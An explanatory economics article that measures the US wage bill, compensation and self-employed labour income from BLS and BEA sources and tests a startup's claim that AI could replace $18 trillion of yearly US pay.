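# AI and the Wage Bill: How Large Total Pay Is in the United States and the World, and What Replacing It Would Require

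## The question and the sums behind it

The wage bill is the total pay that workers in a country, or in the whole world, receive for a year's work. Statistical agencies publish it as part of their record of the economy, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use it to estimate how much money is at stake if machines come to do people's paid work. A prominent example is the 17 April 2025 announcement of Mechanize, a startup that builds simulated workplaces in which AI systems can learn to do jobs. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), put the pay of US workers at about $18 trillion a year and that of workers worldwide at about $60 trillion, and called the market "absurdly large". They gave no source for either number and did not explain what they counted as pay.

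The official US total is much smaller. Wages and salaries ran at about $13.6 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Compensation of Employees*, a page on FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data site. FRED takes the figure from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which keeps the US national accounts. The gap was wider when Mechanize launched. FRED's *Compensation of Employees, Received* shows $12.7 trillion for January 2025, so the founders' number exceeded official wages by more than $5 trillion, or about 42%.

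Both figures can be right, because official wages leave out employers' insurance and pension contributions and everything the self-employed earn. A total that includes these is much closer to $18 trillion. "What workers earn" can therefore refer to several quite different sums, and the right one depends on what it will be used for.

### Jobs times average pay

Underneath every such total is one piece of arithmetic:

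wage bill = number of jobs × average pay per job

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes both parts in its Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), which it compiles from the reports that employers file for unemployment insurance. For 2024, BLS's *Employment and Wages, Annual Averages 2024* lists 155.0 million jobs and $11.7 trillion in wages:

$11.7 trillion ÷ 155.0 million jobs ≈ $75,500 per job

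Dividing the yearly average by 52 gives about $1,450 a week. BLS rounds the total to the nearest $0.1 trillion, so the yearly average could be off by about $300 either way.

The equation can't confirm that a total is right, because BLS calculates the average by dividing total wages by the number of jobs. It can show what average a total implies. Dividing $18 trillion by the same 155.0 million jobs gives about $116,000, some $40,000 more than these employers paid. The $18 trillion must therefore include pay other than cash wages, workers outside ordinary payrolls, or both.

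The total amount of pay lost doesn't determine how many people are out of work. If AI cut the 2024 wage bill by 5%, or $585 billion, there could be 7.75 million fewer jobs at average pay, or every job could remain but pay about $3,800 less, or there could be any mixture of the two.

The average is per job, and someone on two payrolls counts twice. BLS estimates that 149.1 million people held the 155.0 million jobs, which puts the average per person closer to $78,500. The average also combines part-time with full-time work and low-paid with high-paid occupations, so losing a million jobs would remove $75.5 billion in wages only if those jobs paid the average.

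### Three questions and the pay that fits each

People use wage totals to answer at least three questions about AI. How large a market could AI companies sell into? How much pay would AI have to replace to cover its cost? And how much income could workers lose?

The market question, which Mechanize had in mind, calls for the broadest definition because it covers everything buyers now spend on human work. Employers spend more on workers than appears on their payslips. In November 2025, FRED's *Compensation of employees, received* put total compensation, meaning wages plus employer-paid benefits and social insurance, at an annual $15.9 trillion. About $2.8 trillion of that was benefits and social insurance, according to FRED's *Compensation of Employees, Received*, or roughly 21 cents on top of each dollar of wages. By the third quarter of 2026, compensation had reached $16.5 trillion, according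 to an early BEA estimate in TrendForce's *United States* (2026). The market also includes the self-employed, since a client who pays a freelance translator could pay for software instead. Economists call the sum of compensation and the part of self-employed income that rewards work "labour income".

Even a correct total for the wage bill is not a forecast of AI sales. It values work at human prices, and few firms would go to the trouble of replacing staff with AI that costs just as much, so the realistic market is smaller than the wage bill. But cheap AI might also do work that nobody pays for today, and Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring goods and services that don't exist yet. The wage bill would not include that part of the market.

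Calculating how much pay AI must replace to cover its costs starts with the yearly spending of AI companies and works back to the pay that would have to stop. Compensation is the natural measure of that pay because it is what an employer saves when a job goes. Using wages alone would understate the saving on each job and overstate the number of jobs AI has to replace. Self-employed income does not fit this measure well, because no employer saves money when a sole trader loses business, although customers may.

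The starting point for the income that workers could lose is the $13.6 trillion in wages and salaries, which is the money people live on, before tax. Someone who loses a job may also lose health insurance, but the policy's cost to the employer can be quite different from its value to the family, so it makes sense to show benefits separately. People who lose their pay may still have other income. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) quotes Besiroglu as saying that people typically also receive rents, dividends and government welfare. That is true of households taken together, but a household that owns no property or shares would depend on welfare.

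Total employee compensation exceeds wages by nearly $3 trillion a year, so the answer depends on which is measured. If AI replaced a tenth of all employee work, employers would stop spending about $1.65 trillion a year on compensation, of which about $1.36 trillion would be workers' lost cash pay. The two measures also grow at different rates. In the year to September 2026, private employers' benefit costs rose 3.9% and wages 3.1%, according to BLS's *Employment Cost Index* (2026), a survey that tracks what employers pay for labour.

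### Some accounting the rest depends on

**Gross domestic income.** Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces, minus the goods and services it uses up in producing them. Gross domestic income (GDI) adds up the incomes and costs that arise from the same production: pay, profits, taxes and the wear on equipment. The two are equal in principle, because every dollar a buyer spends on output becomes somebody's income or one of those costs. But BEA estimates them from different data, and they don't quite match. BLS puts the average gap since 1947 at 0.8% of GDP, with a peak of 2.7%. GDI was $31.5 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Income*, so an average-sized gap is about $250 billion. A small shift in workers' share of the economy may therefore reflect only a difference between two data sources.

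The equality is a useful check on claims about AI. If pay fell by $1 trillion and the value of output stayed the same, that trillion would have to appear elsewhere in GDI, such as in employers' profits or in the profits and payroll of AI companies. If it doesn't appear there, prices must have fallen, and the gain went to customers.

**Annual rates.** Most US quarterly figures are annual rates, which describe a quarter "as if it were maintained for a year", in the words of BEA's *Visual Essay* (2026). Workers received about $3.4 trillion in wages between July and September 2026, but BEA multiplied this by four and reported $13.6 trillion so that readers could compare the quarter with a full year. This rate is easy to confuse with the total for a calendar year, which was $13.0 trillion in 2025, according to FRED's *Gross domestic income*. Two official wage figures can therefore be nearly $600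 billion apart only because they cover different periods.

Dividing by four is only a rough guide for growth rates, because BEA compounds a quarter's growth over four quarters. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports growth of 4.3%, which means the economy was about 1.1% larger than in the quarter before.

**Nominal and real dollars.** A nominal figure is in the dollars of the day; a real figure removes the effect of rising prices. Nominal wages and salaries grew by $511 billion, or 3.9%, between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. BEA's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026) reports that consumer prices rose 3.8% over the year to October, so higher prices offset nearly all of that growth. Nominal dollars are right for comparing pay with AI companies' revenue or costs, because all of these are paid at today's prices. Real dollars show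 whether workers are better or worse off. Because nominal pay keeps growing, any total also needs a date. Mechanize's $18 trillion is a figure from early 2025, and growth of around 4% a year adds more than $700 billion a year to a sum of that size.

Employers pay the wage bill every year, while a company pays for a data centre once and uses it for several years, so dividing one directly by the other gives a misleading ratio. Suppose companies buy $1 trillion of AI equipment, an invented round number. If the equipment lasts five years, it costs $200 billion a year, or about 1.2% of annual US compensation. Comparing the full $1 trillion with one year's compensation would give about 6%, as if the equipment had to pay for itself in a single year. The share of pay that AI must replace is still higher than 1.2%, because AI companies also have to cover electricity, staff and a return for investors,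 and they don't receive all the pay they replace.

### From "workers earn X" to "AI will take Y"

Getting from a wage total to a prediction about AI takes four more numbers. The exposed share is the part of pay that goes to work AI could technically handle or speed up. The displaced share is the part of that exposed pay which actually stops, because an employer or customer has handed the work over. The capture share is what AI sellers receive out of each dollar of replaced pay. The offset is new jobs or higher pay elsewhere that make up for the loss. Put together:

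replaced pay = total pay × exposed share × displaced share

revenue of AI sellers = replaced pay × capture share

workers' net loss = replaced pay − offset

The chain splits in two after replaced pay. Capture determines who gets the money that workers no longer receive, and the offset determines how much of it workers make up in other ways. AI companies could earn a great deal while workers as a group lose little. If competition among sellers drives the price of AI down to what it costs to run, AI companies could earn little even though workers lose a great deal.

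Readers most often misunderstand exposure because it usually describes tasks, while people think in jobs. If AI could do a fifth of the tasks in every one of the 155.0 million jobs in the QCEW, the exposed share would be 20% whatever employers did next. They might keep everyone and get more done, in which case no pay would stop. Or they might reorganise the work and employ a fifth fewer people, which would remove 31 million jobs and $2.3 trillion in wages. Jobs are also hard to split into tasks. The Mechanize founders' list of what AI must master includes coordinating with others, changing priorities after an interruption, and long projects with no clear test of success, and they wrote in 2025 that the models of the time handled such things badly.

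Their notice goes straight from total pay to market potential. This is at least consistent with the company's stated aim of automating the whole economy, since the exposed and displaced shares would then both be 100%, but it leaves out capture. Besiroglu's comments to the press address some of the missing numbers. Dyos reports that he described the company's immediate focus as white-collar work, which excludes jobs that need robots, at least for now. He also argued that human wages would rise in roles that complement AI, which is a claim about the offset.

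To show how much the shares matter compared with the total, the table below runs the chain twice from the same $16.5 trillion of compensation, once with cautious percentages and once with bold ones. The percentages are invented, and neither set is a forecast.

| | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Total compensation | $16.5 trillion | $16.5 trillion |
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% |
| Displaced share | 10% | 50% |
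| Replaced pay | $330 billion | $4.95 trillion |
| Capture share | 10% | 50% |
| Revenue of AI sellers | $33 billion | $2.5 trillion |
| Offset, as a share of replaced pay | 80% | 20% |
| Workers' net loss | $66 billion | $4.0 trillion |

AI revenue in the bold column is 75 times that in the cautious one. The choice of total pay matters far less. Starting from Mechanize's $18 trillion instead of official wages of $13.6 trillion raises every result by about a third, while raising the displaced share from 10% to 20% doubles the result. The total is still worth getting right, partly because it is the only figure in the calculation that statisticians measure.

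The displaced share and the capture share also depend on each other. If AI is cheap, employers have more reason to hand work over to it, which raises the displaced share, but the seller receives less for each dollar of pay replaced, which lowers the capture share. Multiplying a high displaced share by a high capture share, as the bold column does, assumes that employers buy a lot of AI even though it is expensive. That can happen if the AI is much better than the people it replaces or if one seller has no serious rivals, and anyone who relies on such an estimate should explain why they expect one or the other.

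## How US wages and salaries are counted

Most official figures for US pay begin with a tax report. Every quarter, employers tell their state's unemployment insurance agency how many people they had on the payroll and how much they paid them. The state agencies check the reports and send them to BLS, which combines them into QCEW. BEA takes the QCEW total, adds the pay the reports miss, and publishes the result in the national accounts. In 2024, wages totaled $11.7 trillion in QCEW and $12.4 trillion in the national accounts.

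### What employers report

Unemployment insurance pays benefits to people who lose their jobs, and employers fund it through a payroll tax. Because the tax depends on the reports, nearly every employer has to file. In 2024, BLS received reports from 12.1 million workplaces, covering about 97% of non-farm payroll jobs. If an employer files late, the state agency estimates the missing figures, usually from that employer's earlier reports, and replaces them with the real ones when they arrive.

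BLS publishes a quarter's figures about five months after the quarter ends and then revises them up to four times. In BLS's revision tables, the final wage total for every quarter from spring 2022 to the end of 2025 is higher than the first, usually by about 0.1% and never by more than 0.3%.

The final total for 2025 was $12,259.2 billion, according to BLS's *2025 QCEW Coverage* (2026), and employers paid it across 155.7 million jobs:

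$12,259.2 billion ÷ 155.7 million jobs ≈ $78,700 per job

Private employers paid $10.5 trillion of this and governments the other $1.7 trillion. BLS's *2024 QCEW Coverage* (2025) gives $11,714.9 billion for the year before, so covered wages grew by 4.6%. Jobs grew by only 0.5%, so most of the increase came from higher average pay.

### What counts as wages

Besides the salary in an employment contract, BEA's handbook on the national accounts counts overtime, commissions, tips, bonuses, sick and holiday pay, severance pay and early-retirement buyouts as wages and salaries. It also counts pay in kind, such as meals, lodging and transit subsidies. Most states use much the same definition for the reports behind QCEW. The amounts include money that an employer withholds for income tax, union dues or the worker's own insurance contributions.

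International guidelines recommend leaving severance pay out of wages and salaries, but employers' reports don't show it separately, so BEA includes it. If a company lays off a department and uses AI to do the work, the severance pay counts as wages, so the wage bill may not fall until some time after the jobs are gone.

Stock options give an employee the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. The gain on "nonqualified" options counts as wages when the employee uses them. Someone who pays $10 each for 1,000 shares worth $60 each adds $50,000 to the wage bill that quarter. Under the guidelines, BEA would record the value when the company grants the options, but it lacks the data to do that. "Incentive" options, which the tax system treats as investments, don't count. A rise in AI companies' share prices can therefore increase measured wages even if nobody's work or salary has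 changed.

The definition leaves out employer-paid benefits, self-employed income, and reimbursements to staff for tools and equipment. Wages that a self-employed person pays to employees do count.

### From $11.7 trillion to $12.4 trillion

BEA publishes a table each year that shows how it gets from the QCEW total to its own. The 2024 figures below come from a copy of that table, *Relation of Wages and Salaries in the National Income and Product Accounts* (2025), on DBnomics, a site that collects official statistics.

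| | 2024, $ billion | Share of final total |
|---|---|---|
| QCEW wages | 11,708.9 | 94.5% |
| Plus misreporting on employers' tax returns | 162.9 | 1.3% |
| Plus workers outside unemployment insurance, or only partly covered | 516.2 | 4.2% |
| – of which government | 190.5 | 1.5% |
| – of which other | 325.7 | 2.6% |
| Plus timing adjustment | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Wages and salaries in the national accounts | 12,387.9 | 100% |

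**Misreporting.** BEA's handbook describes three estimates that make up this line. For employers who report less than they paid, BEA relies on tax audits from 2008 to 2010. For tips, it multiplies the sales of businesses such as restaurants, taxi firms and barber shops by typical tip rates from the tax authorities, and assumes that employers report only some of those tips. For employers who file nothing, it uses Census Bureau studies that match people's survey answers to their tax returns.

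The misreporting line is probably the least certain in the table, since the audits are more than 15 years old. Its estimate for 2017 is $94.1 billion in the 2019 edition of the handbook but $106.3 billion, or 13% higher, in DBnomics' copy from 2025. The QCEW line for 2017 changed by only $2 billion. The misreporting line also fell by a fifth in 2020, from $120.2 billion to $95.3 billion, although total wages rose that year. Lost tips at closed restaurants may explain part of the drop.

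**Workers who are not fully covered.** Most of the government line is military pay, which BEA takes from the federal budget. The budget year starts in October, so BEA assigns a quarter of each budget year's pay to the previous calendar year. The line also includes small amounts of pay for judges, elected officials, intelligence agents, jurors and prison inmates.

The larger "other" line covers employers that QCEW misses or only partly includes. For these, BEA uses Department of Agriculture data on labour costs for farms, retirement board records for railroads, Census Bureau payroll data for private schools and religious organisations, and a household survey for domestic staff. BEA also corrects for two differences in definition. It adds payments into "cafeteria plans", through which employees use pre-tax salary to buy health insurance, where a state does not count them as wages. It also adds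 what US residents earn from foreign employers and subtracts what US employers pay to foreign residents.

**Timing.** QCEW mostly records pay when the employer pays it, while the national accounts record it when the worker earns it. A bonus for December's work that is paid in January would therefore count in different years. But BEA rarely has the data to correct for this, and its timing adjustment has been zero in every year since 1992.

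The adjustments add up to $679 billion, or 5.5% of the final total. If all of them were too high by a tenth, the total would be too high by about $68 billion, or 0.5%.

### Wages as a share of GDP

BLS's bulletin for 2024 puts covered wages at 94.5% of national accounts wages, which agrees with the table. It also puts them at 42.8% of GDP, which does not fit BEA's figures. BEA's *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies* has 2024 GDP at $29,298.0 billion:

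QCEW wages: $11,708.9 billion ÷ $29,298.0 billion ≈ 40.0%

national accounts wages: $12,387.9 billion ÷ $29,298.0 billion ≈ 42.3%

The 42.8% share would be correct if GDP were about $27.4 trillion. That is close to the figure BEA first published for 2023, so BLS may have divided 2024 wages by 2023 GDP. The mistake is easy to miss because 42.8% is close to the correct share for the broader total. But multiplying it by 2024 GDP gives covered wages of $12.5 trillion, which is more than $800 billion too high.

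### The 2026 update and the figures for 2025

The reconciliation above dates from BEA's annual update of September 2025. The next update began on 30 September 2026 and, according to BEA (2026), opened for revision every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026, so the 2024 column is due to change.

Part of the change is predictable. The $11,708.9 billion in BEA's table equals the sum of BLS's four quarterly figures as of June 2025. BLS's final figure is $6.0 billion higher, which alone would raise the national accounts total by 0.05%, to about $12,394 billion. The other lines could change by more, as the misreporting estimate for 2017 did. BEA scheduled the last of its annual tables for October 2026, and that edition will be the better source for the 2024 total to the nearest billion.

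For 2025, FRED had BEA's total at $12,966.7 billion in April 2026, before the annual update. The same series has $12,379.2 billion for 2024, so wages grew by 4.7%. (The 2024 figure is about $9 billion below the one in the table because this series leaves out pay from foreign employers.) BEA made the April estimate before QCEW was available for the last quarter of 2025. The complete QCEW total offers a check:

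$12,379.2 billion ÷ $11,714.9 billion ≈ 1.0567

$12,259.2 billion × 1.0567 ≈ $12,954 billion

That is within 0.1% of BEA's figure, so $13.0 trillion is a safe round number for wages and salaries in 2025, even if the update changed some details.

### Why the newest total is partly a projection

BEA publishes wages every month, but QCEW arrives about five months after the end of a quarter. To fill the gap, BEA uses the Current Employment Statistics survey, in which BLS asks a sample of employers each month about jobs, hours and hourly pay. For each private industry, BEA starts from the latest quarter that QCEW covers and extends it at the survey's rate of growth:

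projected wages = last known wages × growth in (jobs × weekly hours × hourly pay)

This method is weak because the survey leaves out some pay. BEA's *What new data lead to the sometimes large revisions in wages* explains that the survey collects regular and overtime pay for about two-thirds of workers, which comes to a little over half of all earnings. These are production workers and others who don't supervise anyone. The survey omits bonuses and gains from stock options. BLS now also publishes hours and pay for all private employees, but these figures omit irregular pay too.

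BLS (2025) gives enough detail to estimate how much that is. In March 2024 private employers had 134.2 million jobs, with an average week of 34.2 hours and average pay of $34.65 an hour:

134.2 million × 34.2 hours × $34.65 × 52 weeks ≈ $8.3 trillion

QCEW recorded $10.1 trillion in private wages for 2024, so even the fuller version of the survey leaves out about 18% of private pay. Irregular pay probably accounts for most of the missing amount.

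Irregular pay can also change suddenly. In St. Tammany, Louisiana, average weekly pay in natural resources and mining rose by $29,561, or 772%, in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *County Employment and Wages* (2026). The cause was very likely a one-off payout. For the whole country, employers paid $3.32 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, when many companies pay annual bonuses, and $3.06 trillion in the second. Multiplying each of these by four would give annual wage bills of $13.3 trillion and $12.2 trillion. Because of such swings, QCEW quarters can't simply be multiplied by four to get annual rates, and BEA removes the usual seasonal pattern first.

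For example, BEA had no direct information about a bonus paid in March 2026 when it first estimated wages for that quarter. It in effect assumed that irregular pay had grown in line with regular pay. BLS published the QCEW figures for the quarter on 28 August. BEA normally replaces its first-quarter projection in the GDP release at the end of August, so the bonus would have entered the national accounts in that revision.

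This replacement can change the total by tens of billions of dollars. In September 2025, DBnomics' *Wages and Salaries by Industry* (2025) listed second-quarter wages at an annual rate of $12,945.1 billion. By January 2026, after the QCEW data had come in, the Federal Reserve's *Distribution of National Income* (2026) listed them at $12,860.0 billion. The $85 billion difference equals a year's pay for about 1.1 million average jobs.

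The estimate for the next quarter, the third of 2025, rose instead. The same Federal Reserve table, published before the QCEW data for that quarter, put wages at $12,972.7 billion. The latest data show growth of $511 billion over the following year, which implies that BEA now puts the quarter at about $13,075 billion, roughly $100 billion more. The first estimates could not have reliably shown a $50 billion cut in wages from AI in either quarter.

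The latest total, for the third quarter of 2026, is $13,585.6 billion at an annual rate. TrendForce reproduces this figure from BEA, and it matches the $13.6 trillion on FRED. TrendForce's commentary calls it "compensation of employees", but the series is wages and salaries. BEA projected the private part of the total from the monthly survey and should replace the projection with QCEW data around the end of February 2027. Based on the size of last year's revisions, the final figure could be between about $13.5 trillion and $13.7 trillion.

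The projection also shows wages rising by an unusually large amount from the second quarter to the third, more than $215 billion, which is over 40% of the whole year's increase.

The last four quarters of QCEW, which include no projection, total $12,531.5 billion for the year to June 2026. This total leaves out the workers and unreported pay that BEA adds later.

### How wrong the monthly job count can be

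The projection also relies on the survey's estimate of the number of jobs. Once a year BLS corrects this estimate to match a nearly complete count for March, which it takes mostly from QCEW. These corrections, called benchmark revisions, averaged 0.1% of all jobs over ten years, but the one for March 2024 lowered the estimate by 0.4%, or 589,000 jobs.

The following year's correction was also large. In early 2026 BLS cut its estimate of the jobs added during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. In September 2025 it had published a preliminary estimate that it had overcounted jobs by 911,000, and forecasters had to guess how much of that cut would remain in the final figure. *National Employment Benchmark* (Neis, 2026) notes that the two previous preliminary estimates had overstated the cut. For 2024, for example, BLS predicted a cut of 818,000 jobs and made one of 589,000.

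The corrected number for 2025 later changed again. By the end of March 2026, the National Council on Compensation Insurance, an industry body, put the year's growth at 116,000 jobs, according to Risk & Insurance's *Slow Hiring Amid Resilient GDP Creates Mixed Signals for Workers’ Compensation* (2026). QCEW, which covers a slightly different set of jobs, shows 454,000 more in December 2025 than a year earlier. The benchmark corrected the count only up to March 2025. For later months, BLS adds the survey's own monthly changes, which the next benchmark will correct.

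These errors are minor for the wage bill. The 403,000 jobs that BLS removed were about 0.3% of all jobs, worth around $32 billion a year at average pay, but they were 69% of 2025's job growth. Such errors should therefore have little effect on an estimate of how much pay AI could replace, though they could change the conclusion about whether AI slowed hiring in 2025.

### Jobs and people

QCEW counts a job if someone worked or received pay during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. Someone who has two jobs or changes employer during that period can therefore be counted twice, while someone on unpaid leave for the whole period is not counted. The 2024 count of 155.0 million jobs was 5.9 million higher than the number of people who held them.

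AI could therefore replace a million jobs without putting a million people out of work. Someone who loses an evening job but keeps a day job has lost pay but is still employed. If the losses were spread evenly over all jobs, a million lost jobs would affect at most about 960,000 people, and some of them would still have other work.

QCEW leaves out many working people. For 2024, BLS lists among them about 10 million self-employed people, most of them outside farming, as well as about a million state and local government workers, 400,000 domestic workers, 300,000 farm employees and 200,000 railroad workers. BEA adds back the pay of the employees in these groups through the "not fully covered" line.

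### Other sources for the same pay

The best-known alternative is BLS's Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, which surveys a sample of employers. AI exposure studies often use it because, unlike QCEW, it reports pay by occupation. It leaves out overtime, severance and most bonuses, which lowers the total. But it also converts most hourly wages to yearly ones by assuming 2,080 hours of work, as if every part-time job were full-time, which raises the total. For May 2024, about 154 million jobs at a mean of roughly $67,900 come to about $10.5 trillion, which is $1.2 trillion less than QCEW. Two estimates of AI's effect on pay can therefore start from totals almost $2 trillion apart if one uses this survey and the other uses the national accounts total of $12.4 trillion.

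The household survey, the Current Population Survey, collects data from people rather than employers. It counts each worker once and can pick up pay that no employer reported, so BEA uses it for domestic staff. It is a weaker source for total pay because one member of a household often answers for the others and people tend to understate high earnings. A wage bill based on it would usually be too low.

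County Business Patterns, from the Census Bureau, combines government records with business surveys to give payroll by industry and county. It leaves out most government employers, so its total should be somewhere near QCEW's private-sector wages, which were $10.1 trillion in 2024. Using it as a national total would miss most of the $1.7 trillion that federal, state and local governments pay their staff.

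Employers report each worker's annual pay on a W-2 form, and the Social Security Administration receives a copy. The total from these records should be close to QCEW's. The records also include groups that QCEW omits, such as the armed forces, but not pay that employers hide. They are the best source on how pay is divided between high and low earners because they combine all of a person's jobs. Average pay per person is lower than QCEW's average per job, even though some people have two jobs. This is because the W-2 records include everyone who worked at any point in the year, such as a student with one summer job, while QCEW divides total pay by the number of jobs in an average month.

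## Benefits, the self-employed and the labour share

US wages and salaries total $13.6 trillion a year. Employers' payments into pensions, insurance and social insurance bring that to about $16.5 trillion. Adding self-employed income brings it to between $17.5 trillion and $18.6 trillion, depending on how much of that income counts as pay for work.

### What employers pay on top of wages

Most large employers pay for part of their staff's health insurance and pensions. All employers owe their own half of Social Security and Medicare taxes, and nearly all pay for unemployment insurance and for insurance against injuries at work. BEA calls these payments "supplements to wages and salaries". Workers' own contributions are already in wages, so the two sums don't overlap. For 2024, the Federal Reserve's copy of BEA's data gives:

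$12,387.9 billion in wages + $2,639.1 billion in supplements ≈ $15,027 billion in compensation

Supplements grew by 13.7% between 2022 and 2024 while wages grew by 11.4%, so looking only at wages slightly understates how fast the cost of employing people is rising.

TrendForce reproduces a BEA figure of $16,488 billion, at an annual rate, for compensation in the third quarter of 2026. Subtracting that quarter's wages leaves about $2.9 trillion in supplements. The St. Louis Fed's *National Income* (2026), which also carries BEA's data, lists second-quarter compensation at $16,349.7 billion, after three quarters of growth averaging about $190 billion each. Another increase of that size would bring compensation to about $16.5 trillion, which supports the third-quarter total.

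The two copies differ by $119 billion for the second quarter. TrendForce's commentary reports a rise of $257.5 billion from that quarter, which would put it at $16,230.5 billion, below the St. Louis Fed's figure. Perhaps $20 billion of the gap comes from definitions, since the St. Louis Fed's series covers what US employers pay, including to people who live abroad, and TrendForce's covers what US residents receive. The rest is probably a revision, because BEA would have replaced its second-quarter projection with QCEW payroll data in November. If the third-quarter figure is off by a similar amount, the total is between $16.4 trillion and $16.6 trillion.

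The average QCEW job paid $78,700 in 2025. Supplements of 21% add roughly $17,000, bringing the employer's total cost to about $95,500. The percentage varies a lot between jobs. Health insurance costs an employer about as much for a receptionist as for an engineer, so it adds a larger percentage to the receptionist's pay, while many part-time workers get no insurance. An employer who uses AI to replace insured, low-paid staff would therefore save more than 21% on top of their wages.

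### Pay and profit in self-employed income

BEA calls what the self-employed earn "proprietors' income". It is what sole traders and partners in unincorporated businesses have left after paying their costs. In the first quarter of 2025 it ran at an annual rate of $2,103.3 billion.

Part of a self-employed person's income is pay for work, and part is a return on what they have put into the business. Suppose an electrician who owns a van and tools works 2,000 hours a year and earns $90,000 after expenses. If a contractor would pay the electrician $38 an hour, including benefits, $76,000 of that income is pay for work. The other $14,000 is a return on the equipment and a reward for taking risk. A robot that did all the wiring would replace the work that earns the $76,000, but whoever owned the van would still expect to earn something from it.

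Nobody reports the two parts separately, so statisticians have to estimate them. BLS explains its approach in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the quarterly release that contains its labour share. It assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector:

labour income of the self-employed = their hours worked × employees' average hourly compensation

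The hours come from the Current Population Survey. A rougher estimate uses jobs instead of hours. Compensation in early 2025 was roughly $100,000 per job, and about 10 million people were self-employed, which gives about $1.0 trillion.

The assumption can be far off for individuals. If average compensation is $50 an hour, a law partner who makes $1 million from 2,500 hours of work is assigned $125,000 of labour income. The other $875,000 counts as a return on capital, although a law firm owns little besides desks and computers. A taxi driver who earns $24,000 after expenses from 2,000 hours is assigned $100,000 of labour income and a capital return of minus $76,000. These errors partly cancel out in the total, but not necessarily to the same extent every year.

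Another method assumes that labour's share of self-employed income is the same as its share of all other income. For the first quarter of 2025:

$15,510.9 billion ÷ ($24,954.5 billion − $2,103.3 billion) ≈ 67.9%

67.9% × $2,103.3 billion ≈ $1,428 billion

Compensation is $15,510.9 billion, and national income, the income that US residents and businesses earn after allowing for wear on equipment, is $24,954.5 billion. This method needs no data on hours, so it is useful where surveys are poor. But there is little reason to expect a freelance editor or a grain farmer to have the same split between labour and capital income as a car company.

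Some analysts avoid the problem by counting all of proprietors' income as pay, or none of it. Counting all of it includes the return on a dentist's equipment, while counting none leaves out the work of millions of people and distorts changes over time. If a company dismisses its designers and rehires them as freelancers, employee compensation falls although the same people do the same work. Someone looking for the effects of AI in compensation data could mistake that fall for displacement by AI.

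BLS also produces accounts of total factor productivity, which measure output against both labour and capital. These accounts divide the proprietors' income that BEA reports into a labour part and a capital part. According to a BEA table, BLS assigned 54% of this income to labour in 2024 ($1,087.5 billion of $2,023.1 billion), down from 70% in 2004.

The change affects the trend in the labour share. In these accounts, labour income fell from 64.5% of private business output in 2004 to 57.9% in 2024. Employees' compensation fell by 3.8 percentage points, from 56.6% to 52.8%, and the labour income of the self-employed fell by 2.8 points, from 7.9% to 5.1%. The self-employed therefore account for more than 40% of the decline, although they received less than a tenth of labour income in 2024. Part of the decline in their share is real, because proprietors' income grew more slowly than output,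 but more than half of it comes from BLS assigning a smaller percentage of that income to labour.

Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, attributed about a third of the fall in the published quarterly labour share over the previous 25 years to the way BLS estimates self-employed pay.

### Profits that may be pay

None of these methods deals with owners who work for their own corporations. Many small and medium-sized US firms are "pass-through" businesses, which pay no corporate income tax. Their owners pay personal income tax on the profits instead. Some of these firms are partnerships, and BEA includes their profits in proprietors' income. Others are S corporations, whose owners can be on the payroll, and BEA counts the profit left after salaries as corporate profit.

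Suppose an architect's S corporation makes $300,000 a year before paying her. If she takes it all as salary, compensation rises by $300,000. If she takes a salary of only $120,000 for the same work, compensation rises by that amount and corporate profits rise by the other $180,000. She has a reason to choose the smaller salary, because she and her firm owe payroll taxes on salary but not on profit. Tax law requires a "reasonable" salary, which leaves her some freedom to choose.

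Economists disagree about how much pass-through profit is really pay. In *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, Smith, Yagan, Zidar and Zwick (2019) used US tax records to follow firms whose owners retired or died early. Profits fell by about three-quarters, so they classed three-quarters of pass-through profit as a return on the owner's skills and relationships. The fall is strong evidence that the owner matters but weaker evidence that the profit is a wage, because an owner's sudden death can also drive away customers and staff who would have stayed after a planned sale. Some of the lost profit may have come from a reputation the owner built over decades, which is hard to class as either labour or capital.

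For estimates of what AI could replace, why clients pay a business owner matters more than whether her income is taxed as salary or profit. Suppose an architect owns her firm. Software that draws as well as she does threatens her profit as much as her salary if clients pay for her drawings. It may threaten neither if they pay because they trust her, and she may even earn more by using the software herself.

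Reclassifying some profit as pay could have a moderate effect on the total. Each $100 billion reclassified would raise labour's share of GDI by about 0.3 points.

### Testing the $18 trillion

The table compares Barnett and colleagues' $18 trillion figure with totals under different definitions for the first quarter of 2025, at annual rates. It uses the data BEA had published by January 2026.

| Definition | $ trillion | Compared with $18 trillion |
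|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | 12.8 | 5.2 lower |
| Compensation | 15.5 | 2.5 lower |
| Compensation + average employee compensation for each self-employed person | 16.5 | 1.5 lower |
| Compensation + 54% of proprietors' income, as in BLS's 2024 accounts | 16.6 | 1.4 lower |
| Compensation + 68% of proprietors' income, the share in the rest of the economy | 16.9 | 1.1 lower |
| Compensation + all proprietors' income | 17.6 | 0.4 lower |
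| 60% of GDP | 18.0 | Equal |

Among the sums of actual income, only the one that includes all proprietors' income rounds to $18 trillion, and whether it does depends on the period. For all of 2024, it is $17.1 trillion.

The closest match comes from multiplying GDP, which was running at $30.0 trillion a year, by the 60% of income that economists often say labour receives. This gives $18.0 trillion. The founders may have calculated their figure this way, though nothing they published confirms it. The result is too high because GDP includes more than $4.9 trillion a year of wear on buildings and equipment, and the rental value of owner-occupied homes, which involves hardly any paid work. With BLS's 54% split, labour income was about 55% of GDP.

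Some pass-through profit is surely disguised pay, but not enough to make up the difference. Starting from the $16.6 trillion in the table, another $1.4 trillion of profit would have to be pay. That is about half of what all domestic non-financial corporations earned before tax, including the large listed companies, whose profits go mostly to shareholders who don't work there.

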